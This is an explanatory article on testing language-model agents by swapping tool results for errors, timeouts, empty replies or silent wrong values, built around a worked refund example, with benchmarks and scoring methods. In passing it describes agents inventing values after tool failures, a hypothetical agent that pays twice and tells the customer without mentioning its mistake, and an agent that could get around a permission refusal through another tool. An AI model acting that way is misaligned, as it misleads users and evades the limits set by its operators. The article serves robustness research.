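# Replacing tool results to test language-model agents: errors, timeouts, empty replies and wrong values

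## What a tool result is, and what it means to replace one

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model carry out tasks with outside software. The model's tools are the functions it can use to do this, such as looking up an order, editing a file, booking a flight or paying out money. Apart from the user's messages, nearly all the information the agent receives about the world during a task is text returned by its tools.

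Researchers test agents by replacing the text a tool returns. The agent instead gets an error, a timeout notice, a damaged or empty reply, or an ordinary-looking but false value, and isn't told about the change. Real tools fail in the same ways. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) lists services that time out, fields renamed in a minor release, and caches that return a stale value of the correct type. Yet most benchmarks test agents with working tools, and *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) criticises them for testing only the "happy path".

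### The agent loop

A *tool call* is a structured request by the model to run an outside function. The *tool result* is the text that comes back as the answer. Between the two stands the *harness*, an ordinary program that runs the agent, executes its tool calls and passes back the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle, which most agents follow in some form:

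1. The harness sends the model the user's request, together with a description of each tool and the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a common text format for structured data.
3. The harness reads the call and runs the function, for example a database query.
4. The harness adds the output to the conversation as a tool result and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
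5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a reply that contains no tool call.

The model receives only a tool's description, from step 1, and the text of its result, from step 4. It doesn't run the tool or see the code behind it. Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run on the provider's servers, so the developer doesn't write their results. Replacement tests therefore use tools that the tester's own harness runs.

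In a weather example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the tool result contains the string "15 degrees" and an identifier that matches it to the call. If the tool fails, the developer can send the error message as the content ("ConnectionError: the weather service API is not available (HTTP 500)") and set an optional error flag to true. The content is also optional, so a result can be empty. The format includes no check that the answer is correct, so a tester can replace "15 degrees" with "25 degrees" and the result will still be valid.

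### One refund, five replacements

Suppose a shop's agent must refund order 4471 in full. It has two tools: `get_order_total`, which correctly returns 84.50 euros for this order, and `issue_refund`, which pays the refund. An *injected fault* is a deliberate change that the tester makes to a tool result or to a call's effect without telling the agent. A *clean run* is a run of the same task with the same model but no injected fault. On a clean run of this task, the agent reads the total, refunds 84.50 euros and tells the customer it has done so. Here are five ways to inject a fault into the result of `get_order_total`.

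| Replacement | Text that reaches the model | What the text gives away |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | `{"order_id": 4471, "total": 84.50, "currency": "EUR"}` | Nothing is wrong |
| 503 error | `Error 503: service unavailable` | The service failed, and the total is unknown |
| Timeout | `Error: no reply from get_order_total within 30 seconds` | No answer came, and the total is unknown |
| JSON that breaks off halfway | `{"order_id": 4471, "tot` | The reply is incomplete |
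| Empty object | `{}` | There is no total, and no reason why |
| False value | `{"order_id": 4471, "total": 48.50, "currency": "EUR"}` | Nothing |

A tool that never replies sends no text, so the harness must eventually stop waiting and write the timeout notice itself. The model receives only that notice, so a tester can simulate a timeout by inserting the same line of text, without waiting the 30 seconds.

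The false value has two digits swapped. The field and type are correct, and 48.50 euros is a plausible price. If the agent passes it to `issue_refund`, that tool will work as intended and report success. The customer will receive 36 euros too little, and the logs will show no error.

### Loud failures and silent wrong values

The 503 and the timeout are *loud failures* because the result itself shows that something went wrong. The 48.50 is a *silent wrong value*, a well-formed result with false content and no error signal. Kraishan calls these loud and quiet failures, Zhu and colleagues call them explicit and implicit failures, and Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, call the second kind "silent" tool errors.

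The 503 and the 48.50 put different demands on the agent. After the 503, it has no amount to refund, so it has to try again, find the total somewhere else, tell the customer that the refund must wait, or make up a number. The error message already shows that something went wrong, so this case tests only how the agent responds. After the 48.50, the easiest thing for the agent to do is carry on. To respond well, it must first suspect a result that looks like every correct result it has seen, and for that it needs a reason from outside the result, such as a price it remembers from earlier in the conversation.

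Sun and colleagues split the agent's job into detecting the failure, working out which tool or input caused it, and planning a recovery. They claim that an explicit error signal can be enough for all three. That seems too strong for a 503, because the message identifies the failed service but doesn't give the agent a total or any hint of where to get one. The claim holds better for errors the agent caused. When a model leaves out a required argument, the message usually identifies it, and the agent can correct the call. Sun and colleagues distinguish these input errors from tool errors, in which the call was correct but the tool returned a wrong answer. An injected fault imitates a tool error, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting a correct call.

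Broken JSON and the empty object are neither clearly loud nor clearly silent failures. Broken JSON contains no error message, but it is visibly damaged, and a strict parser would reject it. The empty object passes every format check and states nothing false. It could mean that order 4471 does not exist, that the agent lacks permission to see it, or that the service has a bug, so it also tests how the agent interprets an ambiguous reply.

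A fault can also be *transient*, meaning that it disappears when the agent repeats the call, or *permanent*, meaning that it does not. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) contrasts a service that refuses a request because too many came at once, and will accept it later, with one that has suspended the account and will keep refusing. Repeating the call helps only with the temporary refusal, but the agent cannot know at the outset which fault it faces, since the first 503 may read the same in both cases.

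ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, combines the two distinctions into four conditions: a fault is explicit or implicit, and either transient or permanent. A transient fault affects only the first call, while a permanent one leaves the tool unavailable or corrupted for the rest of the task. If the task offers no way around a permanent fault, ToolMaze counts an orderly stop as success. Whether a fault is transient or permanent matters most when the tool silently returns a wrong value. Suppose the total of order 4471 is 84.50, but the tool returns 48.50, and the agent asks again to check. If the fault is transient, the second answer is 84.50, and the agent has two totals that cannot both be right. If it is permanent, the second answer is 48.50 again, which makes the wrong total more convincing.

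Some tests don't separate the form of a fault from its persistence. In Gupta's pseudocode for the ReliabilityBench injector, a fault that a retry can fix returns an error message, and a fault that a retry can't fix returns an altered version of the real answer. An agent that does worse on the altered answers may have failed to notice them, or may have noticed and found that retrying didn't help, and it is hard to tell which from the results. Kraishan makes each fault occur only once, and later calls behave normally. This holds persistence fixed but leaves permanent faults untested.

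### The text, the effect and the report of the effect

`get_order_total` only reads a record, but `issue_refund` moves money. When a tool has an effect like this, a tester can alter the effect as well as the wording of the reply.

The simplest intervention changes only the returned text. The agent reads 48.50 while the shop's database still holds 84.50. With Kraishan's corrupted values, the call runs normally and leaves the environment in the state a successful call would produce, and only the value returned to the agent differs. Another tool may still return the correct value because the true record is unchanged. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) define an injected fault as an intervention that makes a tool interaction convey a faulty assertion *v′* about some fact *f*, while the authoritative state of the environment supports a different assertion *v*. In the refund, *f* is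 the total of order 4471, *v* is 84.50 and *v′* is 48.50. This definition is narrower than the everyday use of the term because it excludes a bare 503, which contains no assertion about the total.

A tester can also change what the call actually does. He and colleagues do this in an airline booking task, where the agent asks to change a reservation, the injector blocks the change, and the tool still returns a status of success. In the refund example, `issue_refund` would confirm the payment, but no money would leave the account. The agent sees the same text as it would on a clean run, so it can detect the fault only by checking the reservation or the payment record afterwards.

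A tester can also let the effect take place but withhold the report of it. `issue_refund` pays the 84.50 euros, the reply is lost, and the agent sees a timeout. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) illustrates the agent's problem with an update to a support ticket. If the agent retries, it may apply the update twice. If it assumes success, it may hide an update that never happened, and if it stops, nobody knows whether the update happened. For order 4471, retrying without checking whether the first refund went through would pay out 169 euros on an order worth 84.50. Xu's experiments include crashes before the effect and replies lost or delayed after it. They record what happened at the target separately from the runtime's log, because that log can also be wrong about what happened.

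The same error message can test different things. Retrying `get_order_total` after "No reply within 30 seconds" is harmless. Retrying `issue_refund` after the same message may issue a second refund, depending on whether the tester let the tool run before replacing its result. In Gupta's pseudocode, the injector returns the error message without running the tool, so a retry after that error cannot issue a second refund. An agent that repeats payments without checking whether the first went through would therefore appear safe on that test.

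An attacker can try to take control of an agent by hiding instructions in tool output, for example by posting a product review that includes a command to send money to a stranger. This is a security problem, separate from fault testing, which is used to examine how an agent copes when its tools fail.

### Where the method comes from

Engineers were deliberately injecting faults into systems long before language models existed. In software testing, the faults force a program to run its error-handling code, which ordinary runs seldom reach. Mistakes in that code can be serious. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) cites a study that traced 92% of catastrophic system failures to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors.

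Much of the vocabulary comes from research on dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out that field's terms. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service, in content, timing or both. The failure is *signaled* if some mechanism detects it and gives a warning, and *unsignaled* otherwise. By these terms, the 503 is a signaled failure of the order service, and the 48.50 is an unsignaled content failure. Work on agents uses "silent error" for a reply that arrives and is wrong, whereas a "silent failure" in the 2004 taxonomy is the delivery of no service at all, as when a machine stops sending messages.

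Designers of distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network, have long distinguished components that stop from components that keep giving false answers. A component that only stops is fairly easy to work around. Basiri and colleagues explain that at Netflix, a service whose cache fails can send its request straight to the service behind the cache. False answers are harder to handle. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates the difficulty with generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. It shows that with oral messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement if and only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. Strictly, a Byzantine fault appears differently to different observers, though engineers often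 use the name for arbitrary false answers. The classical defence is to have enough independent sources, but the refund agent usually has only one order service to consult.

Chaos engineering, the most direct predecessor of replacing tool results, developed at Netflix and other large internet companies. Basiri and colleagues, all from Netflix, define it as "experimenting on a distributed system in order to build confidence" that it can withstand turbulent conditions in production. Their best-known tool, Chaos Monkey, shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. A fuller experiment splits some users into two groups, makes a service fail for only one, and compares how many video streams start per second in each. In a test of an agent, the clean run, in which no tool result is replaced, serves as the control group.

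The faults on Netflix's list are nearly all stoppages and delays: dead machines, slow requests, failed requests and an entire data-centre region that is unreachable. Gupta applied the approach to agents and added truncated replies, changed data formats and stale data. Sun and colleagues had earlier used a calculator that gave wrong answers without reporting an error. Asked for (2 + 3) × 5, it might return 21, 205 or −25, and they tested whether the model would spot the mistake.

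It makes little sense to ask whether conventional software noticed a fault. A refund script that receives 48.50 pays 48.50, unless a programmer foresaw the problem and wrote a check. As Kraishan points out, the older tradition measured a system's recovery but not its awareness, because it had none. An agent has some awareness, in the limited sense that it writes down its reading of the situation as it works, so a tester can score whether it noticed the fault separately from whether the customer got the right refund.

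## How a test swaps a result and scores the run

A tester needs a program somewhere in the agent loop to change the refund agent's tool result from 84.50 euros to 48.50. The tester must also decide what counts as a good run, and that choice can affect the conclusion as much as the fault itself. On one benchmark, scoring the same answers in three ways led to three different conclusions: the fault did serious harm, did hardly any, or slightly helped.

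### Where to intercept

When the tools are simulated functions on the tester's own computer, the simplest method is a *wrapper*, a function that receives every tool call and either runs the tool or returns something else. Kraishan built one around the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose tools for files, share trading and travel booking run as ordinary Python code. For the refund task, a wrapper could look like this:

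```
fault = {
    tool:      "get_order_total",
    args:      {order_id: 4471},
    text:      '{"order_id": 4471, "total": 48.50, "currency": "EUR"}',
    run_tool:  true,       # false if the fault stops the call
    permanent: false
}
matches = 0

function call_tool(name, args):
    if name == fault.tool and args == fault.args:
        matches = matches + 1
        if matches == 1 or fault.permanent:
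            true_result = run(name, args) if fault.run_tool else "not run"
            write_log(matches, name, args, true_result, fault.text)
            return fault.text
    return run(name, args)
```

When the agent asks for the total of order 4471, the wrapper runs the real tool, writes both 84.50 and 48.50 to a log that the agent can't see, and returns 48.50. Every other call, including `issue_refund`, passes through unchanged. Because `permanent` is false, a repeated call returns 84.50. In a test where `issue_refund` appears to time out, the `run_tool` setting determines whether the customer has already been paid.

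Some toolkits for building agents include such a wrapper. *Chaos Testing*, the guide to the one in Strands Agents, describes a plugin that can cancel a tool call before it runs and return a timeout or a network error. The plugin can also let the call run, then shorten text, remove fields or corrupt values in the reply. The developer adds the plugin to the agent's list of plugins and leaves the rest of the agent's code unchanged.

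Many agents reach their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a vendor-neutral standard for connecting agents to outside software. An MCP client in the agent's program sends a tool's name and arguments to an MCP server, which returns a result or an error. A tester can put a *proxy*, an intermediate program, between the two. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built one called MCP-Injector. It acts as a server to the agent and as a client to the real server, so neither side needs changes. To inject an error, it can answer the agent without contacting the real server. To inject a wrong value, it forwards the call and alters the reply before passing it to the agent. The proxy let them run the same fault profile on three agent frameworks.

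A tester can also interfere with the messages between the harness and the company that runs the model. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes an open-source tool that changes the model's replies as they arrive over the network. It can cut a reply off at 30% of its length or alter the arguments of a tool call inside it. In the refund task, the model's call might contain order number 4471 while the harness receives 4417. This tests how the rest of the system handles bad output from the model. AgentChaos reports that pass rates fell by up to about 50 percentage points, but this doesn't measure how agents handle false tool results.

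*Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (Gurram, 2026) introduces AgentProp-Bench, a benchmark that also leaves tool results unchanged. It replaces one argument of the agent's first tool call with a valid but wrong one, for example Manchester instead of London. The weather tool then correctly reports the weather in Manchester, so the agent gets the wrong information and no error message, much as it does with a silent wrong value. But if the reply names the city, the agent has a clue to the error that a swapped number would not provide.

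The tester also chooses when the fault occurs. Kraishan's wrapper uses the first suitable call at or after step *T*/2, rounded down, where *T* is the number of user messages in the task. In a task with five messages, the fault can therefore occur from step 2 onwards. Two of the four fault types affect a particular tool and can occur only when the agent calls it. These occurred at a median of step 5, while timeouts and corrupted values occurred at a median of step 2, so some of the difference between fault types could come from timing. Besides single and permanent faults, testers can use AgentChaos's intermittent fault, which has a 30% chance of occurring on each call, or its burst, which spoils three calls and then stops.

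### Keeping everything else the same

The tester should prepare the replacement text in advance and give every model the same text. If the tester generates a new false value for each model, one might receive 48.50 euros and another 8,450, and it would be no surprise if only the second noticed the error. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) uses 120 prepared scenarios, ten for each of twelve fault types, and gives every agent it compares the same fixed tool responses.

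Live tools make this harder, because prices, weather and search results change between runs. AgentCheck, which works as an MCP proxy, handles this with *record-and-replay*:

1. It runs the agent without a fault and stores every tool reply under the tool's name, the arguments and the number of the call.
2. It runs the agent again on the same task. When the agent repeats a stored call, AgentCheck returns the stored reply, except at one chosen call, where it changes the reply.
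3. If the fault leads the agent to make a call that isn't in the store, AgentCheck sends that call to the real tool.
4. To test a remedy, it runs the agent once more with the remedy in place and the same fault at the same call.

The key includes the call's number because the same question can have different correct answers at different points in a run. For example, an order's status may be "paid" before the refund and "refunded" after it.

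Replay works well for tools that only read, but tools that write need more care. If the recorded run really paid the refund, the agent in the faulted run might find that payment in the records and conclude that the job is already done. The tester therefore has to restore the shop's database between runs. To avoid this problem, He and colleagues start every run from the same reset state of a simulated environment.

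The tester must also decide what the agent sees if it reads the same record again. In Iannillo and colleagues' "incorrect output" fault, each word of a reply has a 35% chance of being replaced by a random value of the same type. Two readings of the same order could contradict each other, and the agent might notice the contradiction without ever doubting the total. For a permanent fault, it's better to return the same stored text every time. When He and colleagues secretly block a booking change, they recognise a retry by matching the reservation, flights, cabin and payment method.

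A wrapper or proxy could itself also affect the agent, for instance by slowing every call. Iannillo and colleagues checked this by comparing runs in which MCP-Injector was set to pass everything through unchanged with runs that had no proxy. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no statistically significant difference in any of 18 comparisons, but they could not rule out a slight effect for one combination of framework and model.

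### Did the fault reach the agent?

A prepared fault does nothing if the agent never makes the call it is attached to. Before collecting data, Kraishan ran a self-test on every task to confirm that clean runs contain no fault, that each fault occurs exactly once, and that a corrupted value does not change the environment. Even so, faults attached to a particular tool reached the agent in only 71% to 74% of trials, because the agent did not always use that tool at the right time. Kraishan excluded the trials without a fault, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. He et al. delivered 1,189 of 1,191 faults.

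In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, 55 of the 450 runs meant to contain faults (12.2%) had none. In 29, the agent made no tool call. In the other 26, the injector had picked an intermittent fault that never occurred. The average score for completing the task fell by 60% with these runs included and by 67% without them.

Leaving such runs out may mean that two models are scored on different sets of tasks, because each agent's decisions determine which of its runs remain. Keeping them in can be worse, because an agent that never calls its tools will look immune to tool faults. An early version of AgentProp-Bench credited Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, with rejecting 95% of the wrong arguments. Gurram later found that the model had run no tool in 165 of 175 runs with an injected fault. It usually wrote the tool call and the final answer in one response, and the harness accepted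 the answer without running the tool. Gurram withdrew the "rejection" measure.

The log also records which faults the agents received, which can differ a lot from the planned mix. Iannillo and colleagues gave intermittent faults 8.0% of the weight in their random draw, but only 6 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were intermittent. Permanent incorrect output had 12.5% of the weight but made up 28.9% of the faults. A permanent fault occurs again on every later call, and agents that received wrong output kept calling their tools longer than agents that received errors.

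Testers also need to know whether the agent could have done the task without the fault. He and colleagues run a model with a fault only after it has solved the same task cleanly. This stops them from blaming the fault when the task was too hard, but it means models may be tested on different cases. For one fault, which changes a product option in a shop order, each of the five models qualified on only 18 to 22 of the 30 cases. He and colleagues repeated the analysis on the cases that all the models had solved. One clean success is also weak evidence of ability. An agent that solves a task in 60% of its runs may pass the clean run and then fail the next one even without a fault.

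### What the scores measure

Six measures cover most of what researchers want to know about a run, and each needs an exact criterion.

*Exposure* means that the altered result reached the agent. Other scores can be hard to interpret without knowing whether this happened. For example, two of the evaluators in Strands Agents rate how the agent explains failures and how it tries to recover. Both give 0.5 out of 1 when no failure occurred, so a 0.5 can mean either a mediocre response or no failure.

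*Detection* means that the agent treated the faulty result as a problem. Kraishan gives a judge model the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but doesn't tell it whether the result was faulty. An agent that became suspicious but wrote nothing about it counts as not noticing. Under a broader criterion, a check such as reading the total again also counts as detection.

A *false alarm* occurs when the agent treats a correct result as a problem. Testers find the false-alarm rate by applying the detection criterion to clean runs. In Kraishan's clean runs, the rate was 26.8%, counting only calls that had succeeded. Simulated tools can also return real errors, such as a failed login, and an agent is right to report them.

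To judge *recovery*, Kraishan compares the environment at the end of the faulted run with the environment at the end of a clean run by the same model. The agreement *A* is the number of data fields with the same value in both, divided by the number of fields in the clean run. The agent has recovered only if *A* = 1. Since each model is compared with itself, one that always fails a task is not penalized for failing it after a fault.

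*Adoption* means the agent used the false value as if it were true. He et al. count any message or action that relies on the value, including one based on a figure derived from it. Quoting the value to check it doesn't count.

*Extra steps* are the steps in the faulted run minus the average for clean runs of the same task by the same model.

### One refund run, eight verdicts

Suppose the agent does the refund task twice without a fault. In one run, it reads the total and pays the refund, which takes two tool calls. In the other, it reads the total twice before paying, which takes three, so the average is 2.5 calls per run.

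In the faulted run, `get_order_total` returns 48.50 once and is correct after that. The agent writes "The total is 48.50 euros, so I'll refund that now" and pays 48.50. Before writing to the customer, it reads the order again and sees 84.50. It then pays another 36 euros and tells the customer, without mentioning a mistake, that the full 84.50 is on its way in two payments.

| Measure | Criterion | Verdict |
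|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The log shows that the agent received 48.50 | Yes |
| Detection, in words | What the agent wrote right after the result treats it as a problem | No |
| Detection, by checking | The agent read the total again | Yes |
| False alarm, by checking | The agent read a correct total again on a clean run | One clean run in two |
| Recovery, by amount | The customer received 84.50 euros in all | Yes |
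| Recovery, by end state | All data fields match a clean run | No |
| Adoption | The agent used 48.50 as the total | Yes |
| Extra steps | 4 calls minus an average of 2.5 | 1.5 |

The end-state verdict depends on whether the test compares the list of payments, which shows two payments. Suppose the shop stores four fields: the order's status, the amount refunded, the customer's balance and the list of payments. The first three match the clean run and the list doesn't, so *A* = 3/4 and the run fails. It would pass if the shop cared only about the amount refunded. The verdict on detection by checking is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent sometimes reads the total twice when nothing is wrong. The tester would need many runs with the fault and many without it to know whether the agent checks more often after a fault.

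If a 503 error is permanent and the agent tells the customer that the refund must wait, the agent has been honest and done no harm. Kraishan's measure would still count no recovery, because the end state differs from that of the clean run. Mazumder and Lia's rule for API errors would pass the same run, because it requires the agent to report the error and not invent a value. "Recovery rates" from studies with different criteria therefore can't be ranked together.

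### Two clean runs can disagree

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same agent can do the same task in different ways. This variation affects every comparison with a clean run.

Suppose an agent does each of 100 tasks twice without a fault, and the two runs end in the same state on 60 tasks. It then does each task once with a fault, and 58 of those runs end in the same state as a clean run of the same task. The mismatch rate is 42% with the fault and 40% without it, so the fault accounts for a difference of only 2 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the faulted runs would report that the agent failed to recover 42% of the time.

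Even those 2 points may be chance. If we treat the two percentages as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 100) ≈ 0.070,

or 7 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 1.96 times that on either side, so the true effect could lie anywhere from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 12. To get the margin down to 2 points, the tester would need about 4,600 tasks.

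A 60% agreement rate between two clean runs also makes the agent look less consistent than it is, because both runs vary. Suppose the agent reaches its usual end state with probability *p* and otherwise ends somewhere different each time. Two clean runs then agree with probability *p*², so if they agree on 60% of tasks, *p* is about 0.77.

The invented figures are close to real ones. Kraishan's clean runs agreed 63.3% of the time, and the rate for individual models ranged from 41.7% to 84.4%. Compared with that baseline, only removing a tool clearly lowered recovery. Kraishan notes that three other faults would have looked harmful too if a single clean run had been the reference.

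Setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't fully remove the variation between runs. Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini twice on the same tasks at temperature zero, and the two runs received different labels on about 15% of them. Mazumder and Lia, however, repeated 36 scenarios with stored tool responses and got the same pass or fail verdict every time. This conflicts less with Kraishan's result than it seems to, because a verdict can stay the same while many details of a run change. Kraishan required every field to match after a conversation with several user messages, and used a temperature of 1. But 36 scenarios are too few to show that repeats are unnecessary.

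### How well automatic judges match people

Reading thousands of runs by hand is slow, so researchers often use a program or another language model to score them. They check these scores against human labels with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

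In the earlier version of AgentProp-Bench, for example, a person and a majority vote of three language models each marked the same 100 answers, and they agreed on 75. The models marked 25% of the answers correct and the person marked 38% correct, so they would agree by chance on 0.25 × 0.38 + 0.75 × 0.62 = 56% of answers. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.43, usually described as moderate. A simpler method, which looked for pieces of the reference answer in the agent's answer, had a kappa of 0.049.

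The current version of Gurram's paper, retitled *Auditing Automated Evaluation, Error Propagation, and Runtime Mitigation in Tool-Using Language Agents*, uses the majority label of three annotators, where the earlier version relied almost entirely on Gurram's own labels. Text matching now scores −0.011 instead of 0.049, which is still no better than chance, and the three-model vote scores 0.413 instead of 0.432. The conclusions drawn from the earlier values still hold. GPT-4o-mini alone agreed with the annotators better than the three-model vote did. The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, and Gurram wrote the best prompt after looking at the same answers.

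Perfect agreement with these annotators would not show whether an answer was right, because their reference texts described the task but didn't contain the correct values. Neither a person nor a model could tell from those texts whether a temperature came from London or Manchester. Gurram therefore wrote a validator, a program that uses no language model, to check the agent's calls and compare its answer with the correct tool output.

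The choice of judge changed the experiment's result. Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs, one clean and one with a wrong argument. According to the validator, the wrong argument raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points, from 52.4% to 74.5%. The increase was 2.5 points under the three-model vote, mainly because the vote had already marked most of the clean answers wrong. Under text matching, the error rate fell by 3.2 points, since an answer about the wrong city still shares words with the reference. The validator's figure is the most believable because it checks the facts directly, though Gurram developed its rules while looking at some of the same data. The benchmark also covers mostly older models, and newer judges may do better.

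Judges do better on narrower questions. Kraishan's judge labeled only whether the agent treated a result as a problem, and its agreement with one person's labels had a kappa of 0.69. An earlier version with three categories reached 0.47. Mazumder and Lia's judge scored between 0.69 and 0.87 on whether the agent detected the failure, how it tried to recover and whether it communicated uncertainty. Their two human annotators agreed with each other about as well, at 0.66 to 0.85. Kappa depends on how common each label is, so these figures can't be used to rank the judges.

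Whether the agent adopted a false value is harder to judge automatically. He and colleagues gave one language-model judge a description of each fault and asked it to find the runs in which the agent had relied on the false value. Of the 20 runs it judged in which the agent had not done so, it wrongly reported adoption in 16. It made that mistake in only 5 of 32 clean runs. The judge seems to have treated signs of a problem in the run as evidence of adoption, which would exaggerate how often a careful agent relies on false values.

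A judge can also give a high score to an agent that ignores its tools. In one of Iannillo and colleagues' runs, an agent asked to convert units made no tool calls and worked out every answer from memory. The judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Iannillo and colleagues therefore added a score that counts fulfilment only when the tool-use score is at least 2. With that rule, the drop caused by faults was 63% instead of 58%.

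For the refund, the tester can avoid most of these problems by reading the payment record and comparing it with 84.50. The tester then needs a judge model only for what the database can't show, such as whether the agent told the customer that something had gone wrong.

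## Explicit errors and unavailable tools

An error message shows the agent that a call failed, and often gives the cause. The agent can then repeat the call unchanged, correct it and send it again, get the information from another tool, or stop and truthfully report what it couldn't do. The right choice depends on the error, so an agent that always retries or always gives up will do well on some errors and badly on others.

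### Retry, repair, substitute or stop

Suppose the refund agent also has a tool called `get_invoice`, which returns the shop's invoice for an order. The agent asks for the total of order 4471, and `get_order_total` returns one of these errors.

| Error | Repeat the call | Correct the call | Read the invoice instead | Stop and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `429: too many requests, try again in 20 seconds` | Works after 20 seconds | Nothing to correct | Works, but unnecessary | Too early |
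| `400: unknown argument order_id, use order_number` | Fails again | Works | Works, but unnecessary | Too early |
| `403: this agent may not read order totals` | Fails again | Nothing to correct | May get around a rule | Right |
| `Tool get_order_total has been withdrawn` | Fails again | Nothing to correct | Works if the invoice shows the same amount | Right if no other tool has the total |

After the rate-limit error (429), the agent only needs to wait before repeating the call. Repeating it would be safe even for `issue_refund`, because the service rejected the first request. After a timeout, the service may have already processed the first request, so repeating the call may not be safe.

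After the permission refusal (403), the agent may not be allowed to use the invoice instead. If the shop has barred it from seeing what customers paid, reading the amount from the invoice gets around that rule. If the tool's credentials have simply expired, the invoice may be a legitimate source. The agent can't tell from the message which is true, so it should report the refusal and ask.

The withdrawal of a tool isn't a sign that anyone wants to keep the total from the agent, so using another tool is reasonable. But that tool must provide the same fact. For example, an invoice issued before a discount would show more than the customer paid.

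Benchmarks differ in how they score these choices. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, instructs its judge model to accept several responses to a missing tool: naming the limitation, finding a valid workaround, declining with an explanation, or completing the part of the task that is possible. An agent that fakes a call to the missing tool fails. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, has a stricter rule for a necessary tool that keeps failing: the agent must report the failure, and a workaround presented as a complete result doesn't count. This rule applies only when no alternative path exists, which reduces its conflict with the *UniACE* rule.

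Many other benchmarks give an agent no credit for stopping and truthfully reporting a failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that they don't distinguish such a report from an invented answer, since neither contains the value the user asked for.

Agents may also find withdrawn tools harder to handle than ordinary errors. Lewandowska reported in *Beyond Success Rate* that GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, recovered from 65.8% of errors such as timeouts and missing pages, but from only 43.5% of cases where a tool had disappeared or changed. This evidence is weak because any "plausible subsequent action" could count as recovery.

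### What errors cost on short tasks

Gupta's ReliabilityBench uses a *fault intensity*, λ, between 0 and 1 to control how often tools fail. The preset failure rate per tool call is 7.5% at λ = 0.1, 17.5% at λ = 0.2 and 27.5% at λ = 0.3. If faults occur independently, an agent that makes *n* calls at λ = 0.2 encounters at least one fault with probability 1 − 0.825ⁿ. That probability is 32% for two calls and 62% for five, so longer tasks are harder even if the agent handles each fault equally well.

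The presets also differ in the kinds of fault they use. At λ = 0.2, timeouts and temporary rate limits each make up a quarter of the faults, and the rest are truncated replies, changed data formats and stale data. At λ = 0.3, the faults include suspended accounts and cascading failures. A fall in performance between the two levels could therefore come from more faults or from more severe ones.

Gupta tested only λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both from 2024. Each ran as a ReAct agent, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls, and as a Reflexion agent, which also reviews its own failures. A program checked the final state, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking. Faults lowered performance by 7.5% with ReAct and 10% with Reflexion.

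ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%), though the paper doesn't define a recovery. The difference of 13.5 percentage points has a 95% interval from 3 points in Reflexion's favour to 31 in ReAct's, so the data can't establish that reflection makes faults worse, as Gupta suggests it may.

The comparison of fault types is weaker still. Gupta tested each type in 80 runs at λ = 0.2 and concluded that rate limits did the most damage, with a pass rate 2.5 points, or two runs, below that of mixed faults. Five runs failed with rate limits, three with mixed faults, two with partial replies and one with timeouts. If rate limits and timeouts were equally harmful, their six failures would still split at least as unevenly as five to one about a fifth of the time by chance. Gupta did see agents abandon tasks after a rate limit instead of retrying, so the conclusion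 may be right, but 80 runs per fault type are too few to confirm it.

### Faults from real incidents

Gupta chose the fault mix by hand. Iannillo and colleagues instead based theirs on problems that developers had reported:

1. They collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers in September 2025 and read up to 200 recent issues and pull requests from each. This gave them 103,166 discussion threads.
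2. They removed duplicates, threads about build problems and threads in other languages than English, which left 57,240.
3. GPT-4o labeled each thread with a type of failure and its persistence, or as no failure. Two researchers independently labeled a sample of 117 threads, and the paper reports kappas of 0.93 for the type and 0.80 for persistence.
4. They divided the count for each combination by 13,824, the number of usable failures. For example, 9,075 threads described permanent explicit errors, so the injector draws that fault with probability 9,075 / 13,824 = 65.6%.

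Explicit errors of all kinds make up 71.2% of the mix. Permanent faults make up 91.3%, and transient ones only 0.75%. These are shares of reported problems, and developers are more likely to open an issue about a tool that stays broken than about a request that works the second time. Transient faults are therefore probably much more common in real use than in this mix. Iannillo and colleagues recognize the bias and call the mix a stress profile.

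The injector randomly selects a fault when the agent makes its first tool call. The fault can be transient, permanent or intermittent. An intermittent fault stays active for an average of 4.3 calls but has at most a 10% chance of occurring on each one.

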